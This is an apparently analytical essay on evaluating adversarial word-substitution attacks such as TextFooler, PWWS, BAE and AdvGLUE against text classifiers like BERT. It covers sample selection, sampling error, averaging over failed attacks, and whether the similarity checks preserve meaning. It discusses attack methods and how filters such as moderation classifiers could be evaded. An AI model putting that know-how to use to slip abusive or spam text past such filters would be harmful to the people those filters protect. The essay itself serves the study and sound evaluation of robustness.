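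The same check works between papers. Saxena reports using Jin and colleagues' trained classifiers and the same 1,000 texts. The clean accuracies on MR match for WordCNN (78.0%) and WordLSTM (80.7%), but BERT's is 90.4% in one paper and 86.0% in the other, so the two BERT results probably don't come from identical tests.

### From the test set to the texts attacked

Attacking every test text takes too long, so most papers use a sample. Jin and colleagues, Saxena, and Zhu and colleagues all used 1,000 texts. The attack then normally skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong. This doesn't change the accuracy under attack as long as the skipped texts still count as errors. If a paper excludes them, clean accuracy is automatically 100% and accuracy under attack rises a little. For example, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR would rise from 11.5% to 13.4%.

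Other filters are harder to spot, but the number of texts attacked can reveal them. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports this number. For BERT on MR, it is 850 out of about 1,000, which is what would remain after skipping the texts BERT misclassified, given its clean accuracy of 85.0%. For BERT on IMDB, it is 2,132 out of 25,000. BERT labelled about 22,700 of those reviews correctly, so some further selection removed more than nine in ten of the correctly labelled reviews. The average IMDB length given in the paper, 215 words, is for the whole dataset, so the attacked reviews may be much shorter or longer.

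**Length.** Hauser and colleagues used only Yelp reviews under 80 words, whereas the Yelp reviews Jin and colleagues used averaged 152 words. A longer review offers more words to replace, but it also contains more words that support the correct label. The evidence on which effect is larger is mixed. MR and IMDB both consist of film reviews, but IMDB's are about ten times as long. WordCNN and WordLSTM did slightly worse on the longer reviews, while BERT did slightly better. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded on 90.5% of the short reviews and 93.2% of the longer ones, but the two teams' setups also differed in other ways. So without a limit on queries, it is unknown whether short texts raise or lower the success rate. With a tight limit, they should raise it, since they take fewer queries to search.

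A percentage limit on changed words, like the 10% limit used by Zhu and colleagues, has the opposite effect because it prevents any edit to the shortest sentences. These sentences count as failed attacks and lower the success rate unless the researchers remove them from the sample.

PivotAttack, the label-only attack by Liang and colleagues, first screens out texts that look hard to attack. It makes several copies of each text with random words masked and checks how often the label stays the same. It then computes a cautious lower estimate of the label's stability and abandons the text if that estimate is above a set threshold. This saves queries and doesn't inflate the success rate if the abandoned texts count as failures. A paper that left them out would be reporting success only on texts selected for being easy to attack.

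In the Yelp data, one- and two-star reviews count as negative, four- and five-star reviews count as positive, and three-star reviews are left out. A classifier would most often be unsure about three-star reviews, so omitting them almost certainly raises the clean accuracy. It probably also makes the remaining reviews harder to attack on average, though none of these experiments measured that.

Zhu and colleagues asked their language models for one word, "positive" or "negative", but a language model can refuse to classify a text or reply with something else. Counting every such reply as an error lowers the accuracy under attack, because an edit that only confuses the model then counts as a successful attack. Dropping those texts could raise or lower the figure, depending on how the model would have labelled them.

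**The choice of dataset.** MR, IMDB and Yelp have two labels and roughly equal numbers of texts for each. In moderation data, most comments are usually harmless. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 98.9%. If the people who wrote the 90 caught comments then reword them until every one gets through, the filter catches no abuse, but its accuracy only falls to 98.0%.

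When only abusive users attack, accuracy in this setting therefore can't collapse as it did on Yelp, however weak the filter is. The useful figure is the share of abusive comments that get through, which sentiment data can't predict. The fake news result suggests that this share might be lower than the overall success rate when the attack has to remove signs of wrongdoing. But that is one dataset, and whether the share would be lower or higher for abuse or spam is an open question.

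### Some texts break much more easily than others

These selections matter because texts differ widely in how easily an attack breaks them. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measure this for each text by looking for the smallest edit that fools the classifier:

δ(x) = the minimum of d(x, x′), over all permitted edits x′ that change the label

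Here d is a distance calculated from numerical representations of the original and the edited text, and 0 means no difference. For TextFooler, Raina and Gales call a text attackable if δ is below 0.15 and robust if δ is above 0.35. Texts in between get neither label. They chose these cut-offs after plotting how many texts fell below each value. For BAE, whose distances tend to be smaller, they lowered the first cut-off to 0.03 to get a similar number of attackable texts. The share of attackable texts therefore depends on the cut-off and means little without it.

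Raina and Gales's results put an upper limit on these shares for Electra, a classifier of about BERT's size. They tested how well the classifier's confidence identifies attackable texts and scored each cut-off with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that are flagged. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of attackable texts. The best F1 can't be lower than this, so it limits how large p can be. On SST2, the best F1 was 0.244 for attackable texts and 0.448 for robust ones, so at most 14% of the sentences were attackable and at most 29% were robust. At least 57% were in between. On a collection of tweets sorted into six emotions, at most 30% were attackable and at most 5% were robust.

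Most texts, then, are mislabelled only after a moderate edit. With its default limits, TextFooler made Electra mislabel 76.1% of the SST2 sentences it had labelled correctly, although few of them would have been mislabelled after a very small edit. Because so many texts fall in this middle range, the reported percentage depends heavily on how large an edit the similarity constraint allows.

Different attacks also fail on different texts. Raina and Gales ran four attacks with default limits against BERT on SST2. Individually, the attacks fooled BERT on 63.9% to 80.7% of the sentences it had labelled correctly, while at least one of the four succeeded on 96.1%. TextFooler failed on 19.3%, but at least one other attack succeeded on about four-fifths of those.

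The rankings agree just as poorly. Raina and Gales ranked the texts by the smallest edit TextFooler needed, and again by the smallest edit BAE needed. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks being allowed different replacement words. A sample that happens to be easy for one attack may therefore not be easy for another.

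Because texts vary, chance has a large effect on the results of a small experiment. If 14% of a large test set is attackable, a random sample of 100 texts will usually contain between 7 and 21 attackable texts. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 118 and 162, a much narrower range relative to the sample size.

### Work out the sampling error

The usual margin of error for a percentage p measured on n randomly chosen texts is:

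margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the true figure for the whole population of similar texts will be within this margin of the measured one.

| Measured accuracy | 100 texts | 500 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | ±4.9 points | ±2.2 points | ±1.5 points |
| 25% | ±8.5 points | ±3.8 points | ±2.7 points |
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points |

BERT's accuracy on Yelp under TextFooler is therefore between about 5% and 8%, and the fall from 97.0% is too large to be explained by chance. On MR the range is 9.5% to 13.5%, so it isn't worth debating whether BERT's accuracy there is slightly above or below 10%.

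The formula is unreliable when the classifier gets very few texts right after an attack. If it gets 7 of 100 right, the Wilson interval, which is better suited to small counts, gives a range of about 3% to 14%. A test on 100 texts can show that accuracy collapsed, but it can't distinguish a classifier at 5% from one at 12%.

When a paper doesn't state its sample size clearly, you can sometimes infer it from the reported figures. All the accuracies on MR that Formento and colleagues report are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with a sample of 500 texts.

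Some comparisons rest on far fewer texts. Zhu and colleagues took 20 edited texts from each of five attacks on BERT and submitted them to ChatGPT. Two of the attacks fooled it with two texts each (10%), and the other three, including LimeAttack, with four each (20%). The 95% confidence interval for four out of 20 runs from about 8% to 42%, but the paper still concludes that LimeAttack had the higher success rate.

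Repeating an attack on the same texts doesn't remove this uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack five times with different random choices, and its success rate against BERT on MR had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. That figure reflects only the randomness in the search. Sampling 1,000 new texts would by itself add a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A significance test based on the five runs can show that one attack beats another on these texts, but it is much weaker evidence that the same would hold on 1,000 new ones.

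Some disagreements between papers are too large to be explained by sampling error. Wang and Lin report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SST2 from 91.54% to 6.59%, which is a success rate of 92.8%. Raina and Gales found a success rate of 80.7% for the same attack, classifier and dataset, with almost the same clean accuracy. They used the full test set of 1,820 sentences, so their margin of error is only about two points. Different attack settings are a more likely cause of the 12-point gap.

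## Put the failed attacks back into the averages

Papers usually report the accuracy under attack next to the average share of words that the attack changed. The accuracy covers every test text, but the average often covers only the texts on which the attack succeeded. So even if a paper reports 14% of words changed and 7% accuracy, its experiment may not have shown that changing 14% of the words cuts accuracy to 7%. Papers often average similarity scores over only the successful attacks too, and sometimes query counts.

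### One hundred texts under three limits

In this invented example, a classifier correctly labels 100 texts, each 20 words long. When an attack can change a label, it uses the fewest swaps possible. It needs one swap for 20 of the texts, three for 30 and six for 40, and it fails on the other ten.

The attack therefore succeeds on 90 texts and changes 20 × 1 + 30 × 3 + 40 × 6 = 350 words in them, or 3.9 words per successful attack. Since each text has 20 words, a paper would report a 90% success rate with 19.4% of the words changed on average.

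If the attack could change at most four words, it would break only 50 texts, because another 40 need six swaps. The average number of changes therefore doesn't show how far accuracy would fall under that limit, though many readers would conclude from it that changing about four words in 20 breaks nine texts out of ten.

| Most swaps allowed | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Average share of words changed, successes only |
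|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Three | 50% | 50% | 11.0% |
| No limit | 10% | 90% | 19.4% |

Counting the failed attacks as zero words changed would make the average more misleading. It would fall to 17.5%, so the ten texts that withstood every edit would make the attack's changes look smaller. Those texts belong above the largest successful edit, but they can't be included in an ordinary average because they have no exact value.

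By the same reasoning, the published figures for BERT on Yelp give only a rough range for its accuracy under a stricter limit on edits. Suppose the 13.9% of words changed is an average over successful attacks. Then at most half of those attacks changed 27.8% of the words or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. If TextFooler had to stay below 27.8%, it would still cause at least half of the 90.4-point drop, leaving BERT's accuracy somewhere between 6.6% and about 52%. With a limit of 13.9%, the average alone allows almost any accuracy from 6.6% to 97.0%.

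### A weaker attack can look gentler

In the table above, the average share of words changed falls from 19.4% to 11.0% when the limit tightens to three swaps. The attack makes the same edits to the 50 texts it still breaks, so the average falls only because the 40 harder texts now count as failures and drop out of it. A reader who saw the two results in separate papers might think the second attack was weaker but more careful.

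The comparison in *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) shows how this can affect a real results table. The paper tests several attacks on AG news items against a classifier built on a smaller relative of BERT. The attacks include the paper's own, FBA, and A2T, which replaces words with near-synonyms.

| Attack | Success rate | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| A2T | 15.25% | 13.3% |
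| BAE | 19.50% | 11.3% |
| PWWS | 76.75% | 17.9% |
| FBA | 81.90% | 11.0% |

A2T's reported edits are smaller on average than PWWS's, perhaps because A2T succeeded mainly on easier items. If the averages cover only successful attacks, A2T's covers about 15% of the attacked news items, while PWWS's covers five times as many and probably includes harder ones. PWWS may have needed just as few changes on the items where A2T succeeded. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two attacks on the items where both succeeded.

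This effect doesn't explain why FBA changed the smallest share of words on average, because FBA also succeeded most often. It can insert and delete words as well as replace them, and it keeps the least-edited successful version from many attempts.

The averages also depend on what a paper counts as a failure. Ni and colleagues accept an edited text only if it changes less than 25% of the words and has a similarity score above 0.5. They also print examples from a two-label classifier, which chooses the wrong label when the correct one scores below 50%. Two attacks lowered the correct label's score to 32.10% and 10.54%, but the paper marks both as unsuccessful. Each changed only a couple of words, so the 25% limit can't be the reason.

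### Failed attacks use queries too

A failed attack often uses more queries than a successful one, because it continues until it runs out of edits or reaches its limit. If s is the success rate, the average number of queries per attacked text is:

average = s × (queries per success) + (1 − s) × (queries per failure)

Suppose an attack uses 200 queries on each text it breaks and 1,000 on each text it doesn't. If it succeeds on 50% of texts, it averages 200 queries over the successes but 600 over all attacked texts. Dividing the total number of queries by the number of successes gives 1,200 queries per success.

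| Success rate | Average over successes | Average over all attacked texts | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 280 | 311 |
| 50% | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 200 | 920 | 9,200 |

The last column matters most to an adversary with many interchangeable messages, such as a spammer who needs some of them to get through. Someone with a single message to send would care more about the success rate and the consequences of a failed attempt.

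Liang and colleagues allowed PivotAttack at most 100 queries per review when attacking BERT on Yelp, and it succeeded on 9.7% of the reviews. Counting failed attacks, each success could take up to about 1,030 queries on average.

### Find out which texts an average covers

Some papers state which attacks their averages include. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) attacks 1,000 texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and averages the share of changed words over successful attacks. It counts an attack as failed if the edited text changes more than 25% of the words. The success rate and the average therefore describe edits within the same limit, which makes them easier to interpret together.

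*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports averages for both queries and changed words over "all the generated adversarial examples". If a text must fool the classifier to count as an adversarial example, the query average leaves out every query used in failed attacks. That would be a significant omission, because the paper's main claim is that its attack needs fewer queries.

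Other definitions leave unclear whether query counts include failed attacks. Zhu and colleagues define the number of queries as those made during the attack, and Saxena defines it as the average number made to the classifier. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes its query count as the number of tries needed to find the best attack, which is hard to apply to a text on which no attack worked. It also defines the success rate as the percentage of successful attempts "to failed ones", but probably means successes as a share of all attempts. Under the literal definition, an IMDB result of 88.46% would mean about 88 successes for every 100 failures, so only 47% of attempts would have succeeded.

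Arithmetic can sometimes show that a paper didn't count failed attacks as zero words changed. If it did, dividing its average by the success rate would give the average for successful attacks alone. For PivotAttack against BERT on Yelp, this would turn 1.0% of the words into about 10%, or roughly 14 words per review instead of one. Liang and colleagues also attacked a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a small language model, and succeeded on 3.9% of Yelp reviews with 1.6% of the words changed. The same division gives 41%, which is hard to believe for an attack limited to 100 queries, and A2T's result on AG News gives an even less plausible 87%. The published averages therefore probably don't count failures as zero.

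This check can't show whether an average covers only successful attacks or also counts the words changed in failed ones. The reader needs a stated rule or the results for each text to tell which.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) collected 16 published attacks in one program, *TextAttack*, because researchers had been testing them on different texts and classifiers, which made fair comparisons difficult. The program records successful, failed and skipped attacks separately, and these three counts are enough to calculate clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the attack success rate.

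The counts don't show which texts should go into the averages for changed words and queries. The record of a failed attack may not include an edited text to measure. TextAttack can save its results as a CSV file, and researchers can use such records to report one average for successful attacks and another for all attacked texts, excluding skipped ones.

Clear labels would prevent most of this confusion. *Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image classifiers, uses names such as "queries_succ_mean" for averages over successful attacks and lists the numbers of successes and failures separately.

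### What to report instead

A failed attack produces no adversarial example, so it makes sense to leave failures out of an average meant to describe the examples themselves, perhaps because people are going to rate them. Leaving them out also does little harm when the success rate is close to 100%. But it misleads readers who use the average to judge how easily the classifier breaks.

The argument is much weaker for queries. A failed attack still uses queries that the adversary can't get back, so the average should include all of them. If a limit stopped the attack, the paper should state that limit, because the attack might have used more queries without it.

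A curve of accuracy against the number of changed words includes the failed attacks, because every point on it counts all the texts. Researchers can limit the number or percentage of changed words with TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints*, and the project page gives an example command with a limit of two words.

A median can include failed attacks without assigning them an exact number of changes. Researchers rank all attacked texts by the number of changes needed and put the failures last. The median is defined as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the texts. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, reports the median size of the change and omits the line from its graphs where an attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

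The median doesn't show how many changes the harder texts need, so a paper should also report the number needed to break 75% and 90% of all the texts. In the invented example, one swap breaks 20% of the texts and three swaps break 50%, but reaching either 75% or 90% takes six. These figures show a wide gap between easy and hard texts, which the average of 3.9 words does not.

### Test sets made only from successful attacks

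Researchers can also leave out failed attacks before they calculate anything. They attack one classifier, save only the edited texts that fooled it, and use them as a fixed test set for other classifiers. This saves computation because nobody has to run a new search for each classifier, and it tests every classifier on the same texts. But the original classifier scores zero because the set contains only texts it misclassified.

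Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 100 of 1,000 edited texts, but only ten of those texts fool both. On a test set made from the first classifier's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 90%. Using the second classifier's errors instead would reverse the scores, so the large difference reflects only which classifier the researchers used to choose the texts.

AdvGLUE is a well-known test set built partly in this way. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) took texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and used 14 methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to make the tests harder. One task uses film-review sentences from SST2, and the others are about the relation between two texts.

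The researchers ran the automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and kept an edited text only if it fooled all three. For attacks that change words, they also removed texts with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it if at least four gave it the original label.

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the automatic examples either changed the meaning or also misled people. The overall rejection rate is correct, but rejections by people account for only a small part of it. This breakdown covers two attacks on SST2, where TextBugger mainly introduces spelling errors.

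| What happened to the successful attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because they did not fool all three models | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Removed because they changed too many words | 11.1% | 22.4% |
| Removed because people did not agree on a label | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Removed because people agreed on a different label | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Kept | 9.4% | 10.0% |

An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may preserve the meaning perfectly, so the first row doesn't measure whether the texts were valid. Across the five tasks, automatic filters removed an average of 77% to 85% of the examples from word-changing attacks, and people removed another 10% to 14%. It is therefore a serious misreading to say that people rejected 90% of adversarial examples.

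About 25% of the TextFooler examples on SST2 reached human reviewers, who rejected 63% of them. Reviewers rejected only 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw. These rejection rates cover only texts that had already passed the automatic filters, so they may not apply to all successful attacks.

### What another model's score means

Every text from the filtered attacks fooled the three original models, so those models would score zero on that part of AdvGLUE, which makes up about 65% of the test set. The rest consists of texts that people wrote or adapted from templates, and texts with distracting additions such as random web addresses.

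Wang and colleagues also tested a copy of BERT trained from a different random starting point. Averaged over the five tasks, it labelled 42.0% of the TextFooler examples correctly, so many of the errors depended on the particular copy the researchers attacked. On the SST2 part of AdvGLUE, the new copy scored 33.0%, which is worse than guessing between two labels. This is possible because the test set includes examples that several similar models mislabel.

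DeBERTa, which the researchers did not use to choose the texts, labelled 65.1% of the TextFooler examples correctly, compared with an average of 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tests. The difference is good evidence that edits designed to fool one model often cause errors in another. This matters for an adversary who can't query the real classifier and has to practise on a substitute.

Nobody searched for edits that fooled DeBERTa itself, however, so its score isn't its accuracy under attack. It scored 57.9% on the SST2 part of AdvGLUE, while Wang and Lin found that a direct TextFooler attack on SST2 reduced a DeBERTa model's accuracy to 8.57%. The two tests used different texts and limits, but a direct search can find many errors that a fixed test set misses. The score also doesn't measure how often edits cause errors in general, because AdvGLUE leaves out the texts on which the original attacks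 failed.

Choosing texts this way may also make rankings unfair, because a model can score well simply by making different errors from BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues respond that ELECTRA, which was not used to choose the texts, averaged 41.7% on AdvGLUE, below the 50.2% of a newly trained RoBERTa. Being left out of the selection therefore doesn't guarantee a model a high score.

The results for each task make this response less convincing. ELECTRA did much worse than RoBERTa on two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 23.0% against 45.4% on the smaller one. On SST2 they were almost equal, at 58.6% and 58.5%, and ELECTRA did better on the remaining two tasks. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which also weren't used to choose the texts, all had higher averages than RoBERTa. They may be more robust, or they may share fewer of RoBERTa's errors. Researchers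 could test these explanations by building a matching test set from each model's errors and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

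## Check whether the edited texts still mean the same

TextFooler relies on two automatic similarity scores to reject edits that change a review's meaning, and both let some of these edits through.

### The two similarity scores

Both scores compare vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words or passages. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

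The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

TextFooler first compares the old word's vector with that of its replacement. Jin and colleagues report a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. TextAttack's version of the attack uses 0.5, and according to a comment in its code, the program Jin and colleagues released appears to do the same. The attack can therefore choose words less similar to the original than the paper's threshold would allow.

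TextFooler then uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector, to score how similar the 15 words around the swap are to the same stretch before the swap. The released code mistakenly leaves out a division by π when it computes this score. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians between the two vectors, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.878). With the division, the same threshold would have allowed up to 90 degrees (a cosine of 0), so the error made the check much stricter.

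TextAttack's copy skips the sentence check for texts shorter than the 15-word window. The film-review sentences in MR average 20 words, so many of them are probably too short to be checked.

### Why bad swaps get through

In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler attacked BERT by changing "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label.

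A motorbike is something people ride, but the reviewer meant an experience. The word vectors can't separate these senses because they give each word a single position. The sentence check might have caught the change, but the review has only 13 words, so TextAttack's copy wouldn't have run it.

Running the check doesn't always help either. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) used TextFooler's sentence encoder to score two edits of "This movie is so good". Changing "good" to "bad" gave a cosine similarity of 0.90, and changing it to "tasty" gave 0.89. Both scores are above 0.878, and the edit that reverses the meaning scored higher. They attribute this to the encoder's training, which relies heavily on predicting text from its surroundings. Because "good" and "bad" appear in similar surroundings, sentences with these words end up with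 similar vectors.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this more systematically. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and substituted synonyms, antonyms or random words for up to ten of the words it had changed. Antonyms lowered the sentence similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher on average.

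They also looked at where the replacements come from. For each word that TextFooler had changed, they took the 30 nearest neighbours in the word-vector space and looked them up in WordNet. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. Another 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and about 27 were none of these.

These counts probably make the candidates look worse than they are. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate the 27 remaining words. The similarity checks also remove some candidates before the attack uses them.

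Swapping in synonyms from WordNet can still change a text's meaning, because WordNet lists synonyms for different senses of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb could become "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense of "recommend". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, the attack that uses WordNet, and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word. About 75% used a synonym for a different sense.

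### TextFooler compares each swap with the previous version

The paper's text and pseudocode describe this sentence check differently. TextAttack's implementation compares each new version with the one before it, and Hauser and colleagues describe the attack the same way.

Earlier swaps appear in both versions being compared, so they no longer lower the score. The check allows each new swap to move the passage by up to 29 degrees. Two swaps in the same passage could therefore move it up to 57 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.54, and three could move it up to 86 degrees, a cosine of 0.07. Most edits won't drift this far, but the check doesn't prevent it.

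Hauser and colleagues measured the effect by attacking the same BERT classifiers with three versions of TextFooler. All three kept the minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between a word and its replacement.

| Sentence check | Success rate on AG news | Success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Against the previous version, as in the released attack | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Against the original text | 24.95% | 49.22% |

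The check in the released code prevented hardly any attacks on Yelp. If it compared each edited text with the original instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on these short reviews would rise from about 9% to 49%, with almost the same numerical threshold. A large part of the reported drop therefore depends on one setting in the code.

### What people thought of the edits

Jin and colleagues had two judges compare each of 100 movie review (MR) sentences with its TextFooler edit and call the pair similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. With these answers scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the average was 0.91, which suggests that the edits changed the meaning very little.

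Morris and colleagues asked a different question and got a much less favourable result. They showed crowd workers the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers required an average of at least 4. They collected ten answers for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset.

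TextFooler's edits had average ratings of 3.41 on IMDB, 3.05 on Yelp and 3.37 on MR, close to "not sure". The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that judges give higher ratings when asked about similarity, because two texts that share most of their words look alike even when their meanings differ. That probably explains part of the gap between these ratings and those reported by Jin and colleagues, who also used different judges and took their examples from an attack on WordLSTM instead of BERT.

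On average, only about five of the ten workers gave the most common answer about a text's meaning, so a single judge's verdict on one example is weak evidence.

LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, also found more grammatical errors in the edited text than in the original for 61.2% of the Yelp attacks, 52.8% of the IMDB attacks and 28.3% of the MR attacks. One cause is that TextFooler's part-of-speech filter lets nouns replace verbs. Jin and colleagues themselves give the example of "biking" becoming "motorcycle" in a sentence about a man with headphones.

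Reading a few randomly chosen attacks is often more informative than an average rating. Morris and colleagues print ten such attacks on MR, nine of which succeeded. One changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and another changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough". The classifier had some reason to change its answer in both cases. A third changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which looks like a real error by the classifier.

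### Stricter thresholds leave far fewer successes

To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers about pairs of words with different cosine similarities and chose 0.90 as the new minimum for word vectors. They then generated texts at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, had people rate them, and chose 0.98. The sentence threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because it comes from a different encoder, based on BERT.

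They added both thresholds and LanguageTool to TextFooler and called the result TFAdjusted. The search method stayed the same.

| Texts | Average meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 to 4.06 | 85.0% to 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 to 3.94 | 93.2% to 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 to 4.18 | 86.6% to 10.6% |

With a clean accuracy of 97.0%, a success rate of 5.3% would leave BERT's accuracy on Yelp at about 92% instead of 6.6%.

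The "before" success rates match those implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so the "before" and "after" rates may come from different copies of BERT. That difference can't explain much of the fall, because when Morris and colleagues ran the original TextFooler on MR themselves, it succeeded even more often than the "before" rate, on 91.1% of the texts.

The success rate under the strict constraints stays low even with a stronger search. On MR, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic one raised it only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the average number of queries rose from 27 to 4,432. The genetic search also did slightly better under TextFooler's original constraints. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser rules about which edits count.

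Morris and colleagues then removed the new checks one at a time to see which mattered most.

| Checks in use | Success on Yelp | Success on IMDB | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| No grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| No sentence threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| No word threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |

The word similarity threshold prevents most of the attacks. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeds on 74.6% of the Yelp reviews, even though every edit must reach a sentence similarity score of 0.98. A high minimum for sentence similarity can therefore look reassuring and still permit many bad swaps.

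The grammar check had little effect, but the remaining edits may still be ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, and LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per item. They also found that different forms of a word often have a higher cosine similarity than true synonyms do, so raising the word threshold favours changes such as a wrong verb ending, which LanguageTool often misses.

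### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues collected 100 individual swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each one in an 11-word excerpt. Five workers rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
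| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has the strictest sentence threshold of the four, but its swaps received the lowest ratings.

The researchers then estimated how many edited texts contain only acceptable swaps. If v is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words, the estimate is:

P(valid) = p(1) × v + p(2) × v² + p(3) × v³ + …

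The next table shows how quickly the powers of v shrink. The 24% column uses TextFooler's result, and the 90% column uses a hypothetical value for comparison.

| Swaps in the text | If 24% of swaps are acceptable | If 90% of swaps are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 90% |
| 2 | 6% | 81% |
| 3 | 1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 59% |
| 21 | almost 0% | 11% |

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid by this standard, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They base their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning on these estimates. Almost all the valid attacks must be lightly edited texts, because an average Yelp review with 21 swaps would usually fail even if people accepted nine swaps out of ten.

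The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They think their estimates are too generous, partly because people are less likely to accept a text as more of its words change.

But dependence can also raise the true figure. Suppose every text has the same number of swaps, and 24% of the texts contain only acceptable swaps while the rest contain only unacceptable ones. The share of acceptable swaps is still 24%, but now 24% of the texts are valid, however many words were changed in each. Acceptable swaps probably cluster to some extent, since some texts contain more words with close synonyms than others.

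The sample is also small. With 24 acceptable swaps out of 100, the 95% margin of error is about eight points, so the estimate for a text with two swaps could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The 4% is rough, but the true figure would have to be more than ten times higher for most of TextFooler's successes to pass this test.

### Unfamiliar words and a defence against them

Many of TextFooler's replacements are rare words. In the Yelp training reviews, the median word it replaced appeared 4,240 times, while the median replacement appeared 19 times. The training data therefore gave BERT few examples of how reviewers use the new words.

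Hauser and colleagues built a defence on this finding. While training BERT, they replaced up to 40% of the words in each text with neighbours from the word-vector space and kept the original label. This reduced TextFooler's success rate from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp and from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG news.

They then added a step that makes eight copies of each new text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each copy, and adds up BERT's outputs for the copies. TextFooler's success rate fell to 4.37% on Yelp and 3.93% on AG News, while accuracy on unedited texts fell by less than one point.

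These last figures probably overstate the protection. TextFooler searched for errors in BERT alone, and Hauser and colleagues applied the random replacements to its finished texts. An attacker who queried the whole system could look for edits that still cause errors after the replacements. Hauser and colleagues leave testing such an attack to future work.

The defence is also weak evidence about whether the edited texts keep their meaning. It shows that BERT can learn to handle unusual words, but a classifier could improve this way whether the edited texts were good paraphrases or nonsense.

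### Strict thresholds also reject good swaps

Word similarity limits also lower the success rates of other attacks. When Hauser and colleagues required a word cosine of at least 0.5, PWWS's success rate on Yelp fell from 92.23% to 33.26%, BERT-Attack's from 93.47% to 49.53%, and BAE's from 31.50% to 0.41%. TextFooler already had this limit, so they tried several higher thresholds and always compared the edited sentence with the original.

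| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | TextFooler's success rate on Yelp | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 49.22% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 42.59% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 25.18% | 73% |
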